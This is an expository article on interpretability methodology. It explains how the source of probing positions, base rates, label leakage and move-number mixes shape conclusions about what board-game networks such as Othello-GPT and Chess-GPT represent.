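# How the choice of probing positions shapes conclusions about a game network's knowledge

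## What a probe measures and where its positions come from

A game network is a neural network trained to choose or predict moves in a board game such as chess, Othello or Hex. Researchers like to study these networks because board games have exact rules, so a short program can compute the true state of the board after any list of moves. To check whether a network's internal numbers match that state, researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier or regressor trained to read one fact from those numbers, such as which piece stands on a square. If the probe is right on most positions, they usually take this as evidence that the network represents the fact.

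But somebody has to pick the positions, and the same network can look knowledgeable on one collection of them and ignorant on another.

### Two kinds of game network

Game networks differ in what they receive as input. A move-sequence model receives only the list of moves so far, never the board. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced one called Othello-GPT, a small language model with a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each tile on which a player can place a disc. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained Chess-GPT, which reads a game in ordinary chess notation one character at a time, rather than one move at a time, and predicts the next character.

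Other networks receive the board itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, Go and shogi, learns by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the chess version's input as a stack of 8-by-8 grids. For each position, twelve of these grids mark where each side's pawns, knights and other pieces stand. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a similar chess engine. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the network that proposes Leela's moves, without the search normally used with it. That network also starts from twelve piece grids, and it treats the 64 squares much as a language model treats the words of a sentence.

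Whether a move-sequence model represents the white queen's location is a real question, because the network would have to compute it from the moves. Asking the same about AlphaZero would be pointless, since its input already contains the location.

Othello shows how much working out this can take. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more enemy discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. Suppose Black opens on C5. The white disc on D5 now lies between C5 and the black disc on E5, so it turns black. If White answers on C6, D5 lies on a diagonal between C6 and the white disc on E4, so it turns white again. D5 has changed colour twice but does not appear in the list of moves, "C5, C6". The list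 shows directly which tiles are occupied, but a tile's colour depends on what happened around it and in what order, and the colours determine which moves are legal next.

### How a researcher fits a probe

Each layer of a network turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones, called activations. Othello-GPT has 512 activations for each move at each of its eight layers, and the AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues study has 16,384 per layer for each position. To fit a probe, a researcher freezes the network, runs it on many positions and records the activations of one layer. A program supplies the right answer for each position. The researcher then adjusts the probe's weights until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible.

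A linear probe can only multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. For one Othello tile it has the form

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $x$ is the list of 512 activations, $W$ holds a set of weights for each of the answers "empty", "black" and "white", and the softmax function turns the three totals into probabilities that sum to one. A two-layer probe inserts a step:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2x))$$

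A nonlinear probe first computes several weighted sums of the activations, sets the negative ones to zero (the ReLU function), and then takes a weighted sum of the results. This lets it detect combinations of activations that a single weighted sum would miss. It also makes the result harder to interpret, because a more flexible probe can compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Belinkov's (2021) review of probing in language research, *Probing Classifiers*, discusses evidence that such probes may memorise surface patterns in the data they are fitted to.

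A probe's target is what it has to predict. For move-sequence models this is mostly the board state, with a label for every square. Othello needs three labels per tile, and chess needs thirteen per square, one for empty and one for each of the six piece types in each colour. Labelling schemes differ even for the same game. Karvonen labels pieces as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, and so fits separate probes for White's moves and Black's, whereas Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, keep fixed labels for white and black.

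For networks that receive the board as input, the interesting targets are concepts, which McGrath and colleagues define as any function that assigns a number to the network's input. A concept may be a yes-or-no property, such as whether the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, or a quantity, such as how freely a side's pieces can move or the score that the chess engine Stockfish gives the position. Their probes are linear, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, because a probe with 16,384 inputs could otherwise fit chance patterns in the data.

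Probes can also target things other than the board, such as the players' skill, which Karvonen probes for using their Elo ratings (the standard measure of chess strength). Only games between rated players have this target, so a game of random moves provides a board state after every move but no Elo rating to predict.

### Three places where positions enter

Training games are the games the network learned from. Fitting positions are the ones the researcher trains the probe on, and scoring positions are the held-out ones the researcher uses to measure the probe's accuracy. These three sets differ from study to study.

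| Study | Training games | Fitting positions | Scoring positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Human championship games or random games of Othello | A random 80% of the pairs of activations and tile labels | The other 20% |
| Karvonen | 16 million human chess games | 10,000 games outside the training set | Another 10,000 games outside it |
| McGrath and colleagues | AlphaZero's games against itself | Up to 100,000 positions from human chess games | 30,000 other positions from human games |
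| Balogh and Jelasity | Human, engine or random chess games, depending on the network | 50,000 of the network's own training games | 15,000 games new to both network and probe |

Li and colleagues split individual pairs of activations and labels, so neighbouring positions from one game can end up on both sides of the split, whereas Karvonen separates whole games. McGrath and colleagues chose human positions for AlphaZero, which had never learned from human games, because they wanted to follow the network as its style of play changed during training. With a fixed set of human positions, a change in the score comes from the network and not from a change in the games.

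The score itself is an average. Let $f$ be the network, $a_f(x)$ its activations on position $x$, $g$ the probe, and $z(x)$ the true answer. For $N$ scoring positions from a source $Q$, the accuracy is

$$S(f,g,Q)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[g(a_f(x_n))=z(x_n)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Imagine a probe that is right on 99% of quiet positions and 60% of tangled ones. On a set with nine quiet positions for every tangled one it scores 95.1%. Reverse the mix and it scores 63.9%, although neither the network nor the probe has changed. So the score belongs to the pair of network and position source, and it makes little sense to quote it as a property of the network alone.

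For numerical concepts, McGrath and colleagues report $r^2$, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the concept's variation over the scoring positions. The choice of positions affects both the error and the variation. If a concept barely varies within a set, errors of the same size produce a lower $r^2$.

Belinkov writes that, in probing generally, the measured performance depends on the probe, the probe's data, the original model and that model's training data. He adds that researchers had not studied much how the size and composition of the probing data affect the results.

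### Four sources of positions

A position source is the process that produced a set of positions. Four kinds turn up in this research.

Human games are the most familiar. Li and colleagues, for instance, collected about 140,000 championship games from two Othello websites. Self-play means that a system plays both sides, which is how AlphaZero produces its training games. In random legal play a program draws each move from the legal ones with no aim to win, and Li and colleagues made 20 million training games of Othello in roughly this way. (Roughly, because they describe the set both as random legal moves and as a uniform sample of the end points of the Othello game tree. Taken literally these are different. Drawing one move at a time favours endings that lie along lines with few alternatives.)

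The remaining kind is the constructed position, a position or move sequence built by hand, by rule or with an adversarial search to test a network. One of Balogh and Jelasity's searches plays White against a chess network. At each turn it picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

These sources differ in variety. Human games mostly follow popular openings and sensible continuations. Self-play could be narrower still, since a system that always chose its top-rated move would keep repeating the same game. AlphaZero's training avoids this by choosing the first thirty moves of each game partly at random (counting each player's move separately) and by adding noise to the network's move probabilities. Random play reaches a much wider range of legal positions, but rarely one that requires a long run of good moves. The builder of a constructed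 set decides how narrow it is.

Game length also differs by source, at least in chess. Balogh and Jelasity, again counting each player's move, report averages of 70 and 75 moves per game for their two human datasets, 81 for games between chess engines, and 97 for random games. They had first removed games of more than 150 moves, which probably hides part of the gap. In Othello, the source can affect length much less, because every move fills one of only 60 open tiles.

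The balance of material, meaning which pieces each side still has, is harder to determine, but the way games end gives some indication. Human players tend to resign when they fall badly behind. In one of Balogh and Jelasity's human collections, 94% of games stop before the rules end them, usually right after a serious mistake. AlphaZero resigns hopeless positions in 80% of its self-play games and plays the rest to the end. Random players never resign, and they win back lost material only by accident. Lopsided positions are therefore probably more common in random games than in human games or self-play, but this is an inference from how the games end, not a measurement.

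How close positions are to the training games depends on the network as well as the source of the positions. Random games resemble the training games of a network that learned from random games, but not those of Chess-GPT. Researchers call such a difference between the positions at one stage and those at a later stage a distribution shift. Human games, self-play and random legal play all yield reachable positions, that is, positions that some legal game can produce. Constructed positions can be unreachable, but only some networks can receive them. AlphaZero and Leela can receive any arrangement of pieces, including an impossible one, while a move-sequence model can't receive a position that no legal list of moves leads to. Li and colleagues therefore had to edit Othello-GPT's activations to test it on unreachable boards.

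Researchers may also filter the positions they take from a source. Jenner and colleagues start with 900,000 chess puzzles, then discard those that a weaker version of Leela can solve and those that Leela itself fails to solve. The remaining puzzles suit their study of how Leela solves hard puzzles, but they do not represent ordinary chess positions.

A probe's score can overstate or understate what a network represents. It may be too high, for instance, because the scoring positions closely resemble the training games, or because one answer is right so often that always guessing it scores well. It may be too low because a probe fitted on positions from one source can give wrong answers on positions from another, even if the network still represents the fact in some other form.

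### Three claims about knowledge

Even an accurate score leaves open what it means to say that a network "knows" the board.

The weakest claim is that the network encodes the board, meaning that some probe can read the board from its activations. A probe score is direct evidence for only this claim.

Showing that a network uses the encoded board to choose its move takes further evidence. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of AlphaZero in the connection game Hex, pairs its probes with tests of behaviour for this reason: "Information may be encoded but not used." Probing leaves this gap because the researcher fits the probe after the network has finished learning, and the network's own task plays no part in the fitting. One way to test for use is to intervene on the network. Li and colleagues alter Othello-GPT's activations until the probe's output matches a board with one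 tile changed, and then check whether the predicted moves suit the altered board. McGrath and colleagues warn that such an edit may push a network far from any state it normally enters, after which its output may be incoherent. Interventions therefore also raise the problem of unfamiliar positions.

The strongest claim is that the network follows the rules everywhere, which Balogh and Jelasity call soundness. Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal moves after a sequence $s$, and $m(s)$ the move that the model chooses. The model is sound if $m(s)$ belongs to $W(s)$ for every legal sequence $s$ after which a legal move exists. A single illegal choice therefore disproves soundness, but proving it by sampling games would require covering every legal sequence. Soundness also depends on how the model chooses its move, so a model may be sound when it always plays its most probable move and unsound when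 it picks at random among its top few. The question hardly arises for Leela, because the network's final step removes illegal moves before it assigns any probabilities.

None of these claims implies the others. A model could play only legal moves while storing the board in a form that no linear probe can decode. A probe could also recover the board almost perfectly on every position used to score it, even if the model plays an illegal move after some rare sequence.

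## How a set of positions can raise or lower a probe's score

After the first capture in a chess game, more than half of the squares on the board are empty. A probe that labels every square "empty" would then be right more often than wrong, without using any information from the network. The score of a constant guess like this depends on the base rate, which is how often each answer is correct in a set of positions.

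### Empty squares

Balogh and Jelasity found that their chess probes are biased towards predicting "empty", especially those fitted after the network had finished training. As a game goes on, these probes get worse at placing the remaining pieces, but their accuracy over the whole board stays high because more squares are empty. Balogh and Jelasity therefore also report piece accuracy, which counts only squares where there is a piece or the probe predicts one.

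Simple arithmetic links the two figures. Let $f$ be the share of the 64 squares that hold a piece or that the probe predicts to hold one, and let $p$ be the piece accuracy. Every other square is empty and the probe predicts it to be empty, so the probe is right about it. All the mistakes therefore fall within the share $f$, where the probe is wrong on a fraction $1-p$ of the squares. Over the whole board this gives

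$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - f(1-p)$$

If piece accuracy stays at 0.80, whole-board accuracy rises as pieces leave the board. When 32 squares hold a piece or are predicted to hold one, whole-board accuracy is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.90$. With 16 such squares it is 0.95, and with 8 it is 0.975, although the probe is no better at placing pieces. A constant whole-board score can also hide a decline in piece accuracy. A score of 0.95 corresponds to a piece accuracy of 0.90 if there are 32 such squares, but only 0.60 if there are 8. A probe that always answers "empty" scores 0.875 on a board with eight pieces, even though its piece accuracy is zero.

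The table below gives both figures for the six networks that Balogh and Jelasity trained only to predict the next token of a game. The last column uses the formula backwards to find how many squares held or seemed to hold a piece. (Both accuracies are averages over many positions, so this number is also an average, and it gives more weight to positions where the probe made more mistakes.)

| Training games | Accuracy over all squares | Piece accuracy | Implied number of squares |
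|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 0.842 | 0.601 | 25.4 |
| 2 million random games | 0.918 | 0.786 | 24.5 |
| 10 million random games | 0.955 | 0.881 | 24.0 |
| 500,000 human games | 0.901 | 0.747 | 25.0 |
| 8 million engine games | 0.964 | 0.886 | 20.2 |
| 16 million human games (Lichess) | 0.970 | 0.918 | 23.6 |

Over all squares, the probe for the Lichess network scores 0.970 and the probe for the network trained on 500,000 random games scores 0.842. On occupied squares alone, they score 0.918 and 0.601, so the probe for the random-game network is wrong about two in five of those squares. Including empty squares hides much of this difference, but it doesn't explain why the random-game network scores lower. If both probes had been tested on positions with the Lichess share of occupied squares, the gap of thirteen points over all squares would have shrunk by only about one point.

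The share matters much more in the comparison between the engine-game network and the one trained on 10 million random games. The engine-game network leads by 0.9 points over all squares but by only 0.5 points on pieces. If the random-game probe kept its piece accuracy but had 20.2 pieces to classify instead of 24.0, it would score 0.963, removing most of the engine-game network's lead.

We still can't tell from piece accuracy whether human positions are easier to read than random ones. Balogh and Jelasity fitted each probe on games from the network's own training set, so the network and the positions change together from row to row. Piece accuracy differs by about 15 points between the networks trained on 500,000 human games and 500,000 random games, and either the network or the positions could be responsible. The amount of training clearly matters, since piece accuracy rises from 0.601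 to 0.881 among the random-game networks alone. Piece accuracy can also be high on random positions. It reached 0.955 when Balogh and Jelasity trained a network on the same 500,000 random games but also rewarded it for making the board readable to a linear probe.

They also tried to correct the bias by giving squares with pieces 2 to 20 times the weight of empty squares when fitting the probe. Piece accuracy improved slightly and overall accuracy fell slightly. Reporting piece accuracy is therefore more useful than trying to correct the bias during training, at least with this method.

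Even without a network, there are better guesses than a constant "empty". Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, compares Othello probes with two of them. One gives each tile its most common state, and the other gives each tile its most common state at that turn. The second guess uses the turn number, which the probe doesn't receive, but Baldwin considers it the fairer comparison because a probe can probably extract the length of the game from the activations quite easily.

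Base rates can even reverse a ranking. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation*, used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach small general-purpose language models to play tic-tac-toe from a written description of the board. Their best model found a best move in 83.1% of positions with at most two legal moves and in 63.6% of positions with five or more. It looks as though the model is better at the simple positions. But a random legal move would be a best move 76.0% of the time in the simple positions and 39.2% of the time in the complicated ones. If we measure how much of the distance between chance and perfection the model covers, it covers about 30% on the simple positions and 40% on the complicated ones. These figures describe moves and not probes, but the same correction applies to a probe's score:

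$$\text{score above chance} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

### Constructed positions that give away the answer

A set of positions can mislead even if every answer is equally common. If an easily detected feature correlates with the right answer, a probe can score well by detecting that feature instead. Machine-learning researchers call this label leakage. Constructed positions are especially prone to it, because whoever builds them has to make the two classes different somehow.

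Nagar and Tan's tic-tac-toe boards are a good example. Each of the nine squares can be empty, X or O, which gives $3^9 = 19{,}683$ possible boards, but only 5,478 of them are reachable. Nagar and Tan took 5,000 unreachable boards, balanced across types of violation, and fitted probes to tell them apart from reachable ones. The probes did so with an AUC of 1.00 at every layer. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unreachable board gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen reachable one. Guessing gives 0.5.)

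The models had never trained on unreachable boards, but the result doesn't necessarily show that they had learned which positions the rules allow. Nagar and Tan attribute it partly to "surface count differences". X moves first and the players alternate, so a reachable board has either as many Xs as Os or one more X. Of the 19,683 boards, 6,046 satisfy this condition, and 5,478 of those are reachable. The other 568 include a board with three Xs along the top row and three Os along the bottom row, which can't happen because the game stops at the first completed line. The remaining 13,637 boards, or 96% of all unreachable boards, have the wrong number of Xs or Os.

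If the 5,000 test boards are all different, at most 568 of them have normal counts. A rule that only counts Xs and Os would then reach an AUC of at least 0.94. The probes did better than this minimum, so they may also have detected something about the boards with normal counts. But that could simply be two completed lines, which are visible in the description the model receives.

Nagar and Tan fitted the same probes to the language model as it was before any tic-tac-toe training and again found an AUC of 1.00, so the game training can't be what made the two classes separable. They also refitted the probe on 999 shuffles of the labels. The best result on shuffled legality labels was 0.56, which shows that the probe could not reach a high score on arbitrary labels.

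Shuffling the labels can't reveal a leak, however, because it breaks their link to the piece counts as well as their link to the rules. To find the leak, a researcher could fit a classifier to only the numbers of Xs and Os and compare its score with the probe's. It would be better still to keep only the 568 unreachable boards with normal counts and compare them with reachable boards that have the same numbers of Xs and Os.

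Baldwin's experiment with biased players shows that positions can leak much of a probe's answer even when the experiment wasn't designed to test for leaks. Baldwin generated 5 million Othello games, each with players who preferred one of the four corners. The players chose the legal move ranked highest for their corner 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. A probe on a network trained on these games identified the corner with up to 99% accuracy. Discs pile up near the preferred corner, so a probe could get most of the answer from any network that represents the board. The 25% accuracy expected from guessing among four corners is therefore too low a baseline for this result.

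To measure this, Baldwin fitted the same kind of probe to a network trained only on unbiased random games, and it reached 93%. The relevant gap is therefore 6 points rather than 74. Baldwin thinks this gap suggests that the network trained on biased games represents player type directly. That seems reasonable, though a better representation of crowded corners might also account for some of the gap. The control is useful because the network learned the game, but its training gave it no reason to learn the label. An untrained network would have been a weaker control here because it has no learned board representation from which to infer the corner.

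Inserting illegal moves into ordinary games raises a similar problem. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) divided illegal Othello moves into three types: moves onto an occupied tile, moves that trap no enemy disc, and moves that would have been legal for the opponent. Linear probes on Othello-GPT separated illegal moves from legal ones and distinguished the three types. A move onto an occupied tile usually repeats an entry in the list of moves, so a probe could in principle detect it from the repetition without any information about colours. But the probes separated this type least well from legal moves, so they evidently did not use the repetition as fully as they could have.

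Cao and colleagues also built a detector that uses no labels, so label leakage cannot raise its score. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next, and compares the turns just before a given move with the turns from that move on. Its AUC was about 0.68 for illegal moves in general, 0.76 for moves that trap nothing and 0.60 for moves onto occupied tiles. These scores are much lower than those of the supervised probes, but leakage explains at most part of the difference, because the detector also discards a lot of genuine information when it reduces 512 activations to a single distance.

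### When a probe fails on a new source

The choice of positions can inflate a probe's score, as in the cases so far, but it can also lead us to underestimate the network's knowledge.

Suppose a linear probe fitted on human games scores well on those games but badly on random ones. The network may not encode the board on random games, or it may encode it in a different direction. A linear probe has fixed weights, so it reads each fact along one fixed direction in the space of activations. If the network encodes "black disc on D5" along a different direction on random games, the probe will fail to detect the disc even though the information is present.

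The direction a probe learns also depends on the positions used to fit it. In one of Baldwin's experiments, an edit meant to flip the disc on A1 also flipped the disc on B2 in the network's representation of the board, because the probe's directions for the two tiles overlap. Baldwin suggests that the probe may have learned to use B2 as a weak proxy for A1. Something similar could easily happen in chess. After castling, a white king on g1 usually has a rook on f1 beside it, so a rook probe fitted on human games might partly detect the king. In random games the two pieces seldom stand together, so the probe would make mistakes even if the network encoded rooks in the same way.

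A researcher can distinguish these possibilities in four steps, where the probe works on source A and fails on source B.

1. Fit the probe on A and score it on held-out positions from both A and B.
2. Refit, that is, fit a new probe on positions from B and score it on other positions from B.
3. Fit and score a probe on B in the same way for an untrained control, a copy of the network with random weights.
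4. Make each of these comparisons at equal move numbers.

Here $f$ is the network, $f_0$ is the untrained control, $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the probes fitted to the network on A and B, and $g_0$ is the probe fitted to the control on B. If the network encodes the fact on B in another direction, $S(f,g_B,B)$ should be well above both $S(f,g_A,B)$ and $S(f_0,g_0,B)$. If the network doesn't encode the fact on B, $g_B$ should score little better there than $g_A$, and about the same as the control's probe.

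The next table gives invented tile accuracies for linear probes on two imaginary Othello networks, all after move 30.

| Measurement (invented numbers) | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on human games, scored on human games | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fitted on human games, scored on random games | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Refitted on random games, scored on random games | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Untrained control, fitted and scored on random games | 0.67 | 0.67 |
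| Most common state of each tile in random games at move 30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Refitting the probe shows that the two networks differ on random games, although the second row alone would suggest that both fail to encode the board there. Network 1 gains only 3 points and ends up 2 points above the untrained control, so its training has not made the board available to a linear probe at this layer on these games. Network 2 gains 27 points and ends up 26 points above the control, so it does encode the board on random games, but in a different direction from the one the original probe used.

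The control is needed because a network with random weights still passes on some information about the moves it receives. Li and colleagues probed a randomly initialised Othello-GPT for this reason. If the untrained control in the Network 2 column had scored 0.91 instead of 0.67, we could have concluded very little from the refit about what the network learned.

A refit can fail even if the network encodes the fact. The fact might be in a form that a linear probe can't read, or at another layer, or the researcher might have used too few positions to find the direction. For Network 2, it would also help to fit one probe on a mixture of human and random games. If that probe did well on both, then one direction works for both sources, and the original probe missed it by relying on some regularity of human games. If the mixed probe did badly while separate probes for human and random games did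 well, this would be better evidence that the network encodes the board differently in the two kinds of games.

Equal move numbers matter because probes often get worse as a game goes on. Suppose a probe scores 0.98 on early positions and 0.80 on late ones, whether they come from A or B. If 70% of the positions from A are early and 30% are late, it scores 0.926 on A. With these shares reversed on B, it scores 0.854. The different mix of early and late positions causes the whole drop of about 7 points, which could be mistaken for a failure to transfer. Random chess games run longer than human ones, so they could easily produce such a gap. Cao and colleagues avoided the problem in their detector by comparing each step with steps at the same move number in 2,000 legal games.

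A study of language models shows how to check for the same problem. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning leads to success when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far along a state is. One control assigns the same random label to all states at a given step, so a probe can predict the label only by identifying the step. Another shuffles the true labels among states at the same step. For the layers in the main analysis, all 50 real probes beat the probes fitted to shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other. The equivalent for a board game would be to shuffle the labels only among positions with the same move number.

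### Evidence from other layers and other rules

In both Baldwin's study and a newer one on variants of Othello, some probes lose accuracy on data other than the data they were fitted on. Neither study changes only the source of the positions, but they show that both explanations occur in practice.

Baldwin applied probes fitted on one layer of Othello-GPT to other layers without refitting them, a method called zero-shot transfer. The layer 6 probe did as well on the early layers as those layers' own probes, but its accuracy clearly dropped on layers 7 and 8. Probes that Baldwin fitted separately on those two layers scored above 97%, so the board was still linearly readable there. Baldwin suggests that the representation may change as the network computes its final legal moves.

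In the reverse transfer, probes from the other layers scored higher on layer 6's activations than on the activations they had been fitted to. So a probe may do better on new data if the fact is easier to read there. A good transfer score for A's probe on B therefore doesn't mean that the network encodes the fact equally well on both.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained small networks on random games from two versions of Othello at once. In a version called Iago, the rules are unchanged but the tokens that stand for the tiles are scrambled. They fitted a separate linear probe for each version and compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average similarity was 0.03, no higher than for random directions. They then looked for a single rotation per layer to align one probe's directions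 with the other's. After the rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions put through the same procedure.

This is a clear case of a network representing the same facts in different directions. A probe fitted to ordinary Othello would presumably fail on Iago games, while one refitted to Iago succeeds. The match also appears in the network's output. Chawla and colleagues fed the network ordinary Othello games, rotated its activations at one layer, and checked whether its output suited the corresponding Iago games. On a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1 and random guessing scores 0, the network scored −2.9 without the rotation and almost perfectly with the rotation at any layer except the last.

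They also found a case in which the board really does seem to be missing from the network. In a version of Othello called DelFlank, a player places a disc next to one of their own, and trapped discs disappear instead of flipping. Some long move sequences are legal in both ordinary Othello and DelFlank, but DelFlank allows so many other moves that random DelFlank games almost never produce them. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, the researchers expect about 19,500 to be legal in both versions at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most about one after move 12. A network given a long sequence of this kind therefore does best to treat it as ordinary Othello.

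The DelFlank probe works well on random DelFlank games. On the long shared sequences, its accuracy at layer 5 fell to about 67%, while the probe for ordinary Othello scored about 99% on the same inputs. Each probe was scored against the board that its own rules produce. The high Othello score shows that the activations were not generally garbled. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network had in effect selected ordinary Othello, and that its representation of the DelFlank board had degraded.

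The researchers got the 67% without refitting the probe on the shared sequences, so this figure alone can't rule out that the complete DelFlank board is encoded in another direction. A further experiment makes that explanation less likely. They pushed the activations at layer 2 in the direction that separates DelFlank games from ordinary ones, and the accuracy of the unchanged DelFlank probe at layer 5 rose from 67.1% to 77.4%. A push at layer 3 raised it to 75.8%. If the complete board had already been encoded in another direction, there would be no obvious reason for the original probe's accuracy to improve. Still, 77.4% is far from a full recovery, and refitting the probe would be useful.

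### What a successful refit leaves open

A probe refit on B can succeed because the probe itself has learned the task. This is especially a concern with move-sequence models, because the list of moves completely determines the board. If the activations preserve the whole list, a powerful enough probe with enough data could compute the board from it, even if the network never does.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this in language research. They fitted probes to label words in a sentence by part of speech, such as noun or verb. For comparison they created a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets one random label and keeps it wherever it appears. There is no grammar to discover in these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They define selectivity as

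$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was far better at learning arbitrary labels, so its accuracy on parts of speech is weaker evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that smaller hidden layers raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy, as did fewer training examples on the part-of-speech task. For a refit on B, this suggests using a linear probe and checking how few positions from B it needs.

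Control tasks need to be changed before they can be used for board games. Words recur, so a probe can memorise the label of "dog" from one sentence and apply it in the next. Most positions beyond the opening occur only once, so if each position had a random label, a probe could not predict the labels in held-out games, however flexible it was. A usable control has to assign its labels to something that recurs, such as the last move or the move number.

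The reasoning behind control tasks assumes that only the probe can learn random labels, but even in language, information in the network may also help. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that queries a language model through a prompt instead of fitting a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it would have counted as the least selective method, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption about random labels. A game network, for instance, very likely encodes the last move, so a high score on labels attached to the last move would not be due to the probe alone.

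High selectivity shows that a representation encodes the target property only if nothing else in the data correlates with that property. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign of such encoding without this condition. Nagar and Tan's legality probe was about as selective as a probe can be, scoring 1.00 on the true labels and about 0.50 on shuffled ones, yet piece counts account for much of what it could have detected.

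If a refit on B passes all of these checks, the network encodes the fact on B, but it might not use that fact to choose its moves.

In the tic-tac-toe model, probes could read whose turn it was with an AUC of 1.00 throughout training. Nagar and Tan then edited the activations by adding the direction that separates X's turn from O's, at six layers and several strengths, but the model never switched from X's moves to O's. Very large pushes in random directions did disrupt its output, so the edits were reaching the computation. Nagar and Tan also copied whole activations between pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece. After copying at layer 25 of 28, the model played the best move for the other board in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 12 of 100 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing, even though the board was readable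 in the middle layers too.

Although Baldwin's player-type probe was 99% accurate, pushing the activations towards another corner never fully removed the network's original preference, though it could make that corner's move the most likely one. In the chess networks, Balogh and Jelasity calculated which changes to the final layer would most improve the probe's answer and which would most improve the predicted move. These changes were almost perpendicular in every network, which suggests that the probe and the move prediction rely on different parts of the activations. This result covers only the final layer, and the network could have used the board in earlier layers. But the adversarial sequences they designed to confuse the probe were also fairly poor at forcing illegal moves.

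The evidence that the network uses the board information a probe finds is stronger in the Othello variants. Chawla and colleagues used a probe fitted on one set of rules to edit the network's internal board while it was playing by another. Its predicted moves followed the edited board nearly as well as with the matching probe. This worked even for ordinary Othello and DelFlank, whose probe directions have a similarity of only about 0.67. The researchers edited all eight layers at once, which they say may be more than necessary.

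## Othello-GPT probed on human games and on random games

Li and colleagues trained one copy of Othello-GPT on human championship games and another on random legal games, then fitted the same kinds of probe to both. Their best probe made more than five times as many mistakes on the network trained on human games. This could mean that a network learns the board better from random games, or that the board is harder to decode in positions from human games. We can't tell which from this experiment, because its two halves differ in too many ways.

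### Two networks and their probes

Li and colleagues set aside a random fifth of their 140,526 human games for validation, leaving about 112,000 for training. The random set has 20 million games for training and another 3.8 million for validation. Both networks have the same eight-layer design and start with no information about how the 60 move tokens are arranged on the board, so they have to learn from the games that, for example, C4 is next to B4.

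The next table gives the lowest probe error at any layer, along with how often the network's most probable next move was illegal.

| Network | Linear probe error | Two-layer probe error | Illegal top moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained control | 26.7% | 25.4% | 93.29% |
| Trained on about 112,000 human games | 23.6% | 9.4% | 5.17% |
| Trained on 20 million random games | 20.4% | 1.7% | 0.01% |

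Random variation in fitting the probes can't explain these gaps. When Li and colleagues repeated the probe experiments with 100 random seeds, the standard deviation of each error rate was at most 0.1 points.

To interpret the errors, we need a baseline, such as the error from guessing "empty" for every tile. Li and colleagues put this error at 52.95% in their main text but at 47% in a footnote. The main text is right. After $t$ moves the board holds $4+t$ discs, so over the first 59 moves of a full game an average of 34 of the 64 tiles are occupied. Guessing "empty" is therefore wrong about 53% of the time, and the footnote's 47% matches how often it is right.

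The guess that Baldwin considers fairer is each tile's most common state at that turn. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, put its error at 38.2% for random games.

The linear probe on the untrained control does better still, with an error of 26.7%. A probe that identified every occupied tile but assigned colours at random would be wrong on half of the 53% of tiles that hold discs, for an error of 26.6%. This suggests that the probe on the untrained control recovers only which tiles are occupied. Random weights preserve some of the list of moves, which shows the occupied tiles but not their colours.

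Counting only the tiles that hold discs makes the gap between the trained networks look larger. If every mistake falls on such a tile, the best probe misjudges about 18% of discs for the human-game network, about 3% for the random-game network and 48% for the untrained control. These are upper bounds, since some mistakes may fall on empty tiles. The human-game network therefore clearly encodes a lot about disc colours, even though its error rate is much higher than the random-game network's.

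### The same positions with different labels

The linear probes in the table identify disc colours barely better than a coin toss would. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board, it doesn't do so in a simple linear form.

Nanda and colleagues probed the published random-game network again, replacing the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the player to move. The accuracy of the best linear probe rose from 75.0% to 99.6%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own network on random games and got almost the same result, with 75.8% for the old labels and 99.5% for the new ones.

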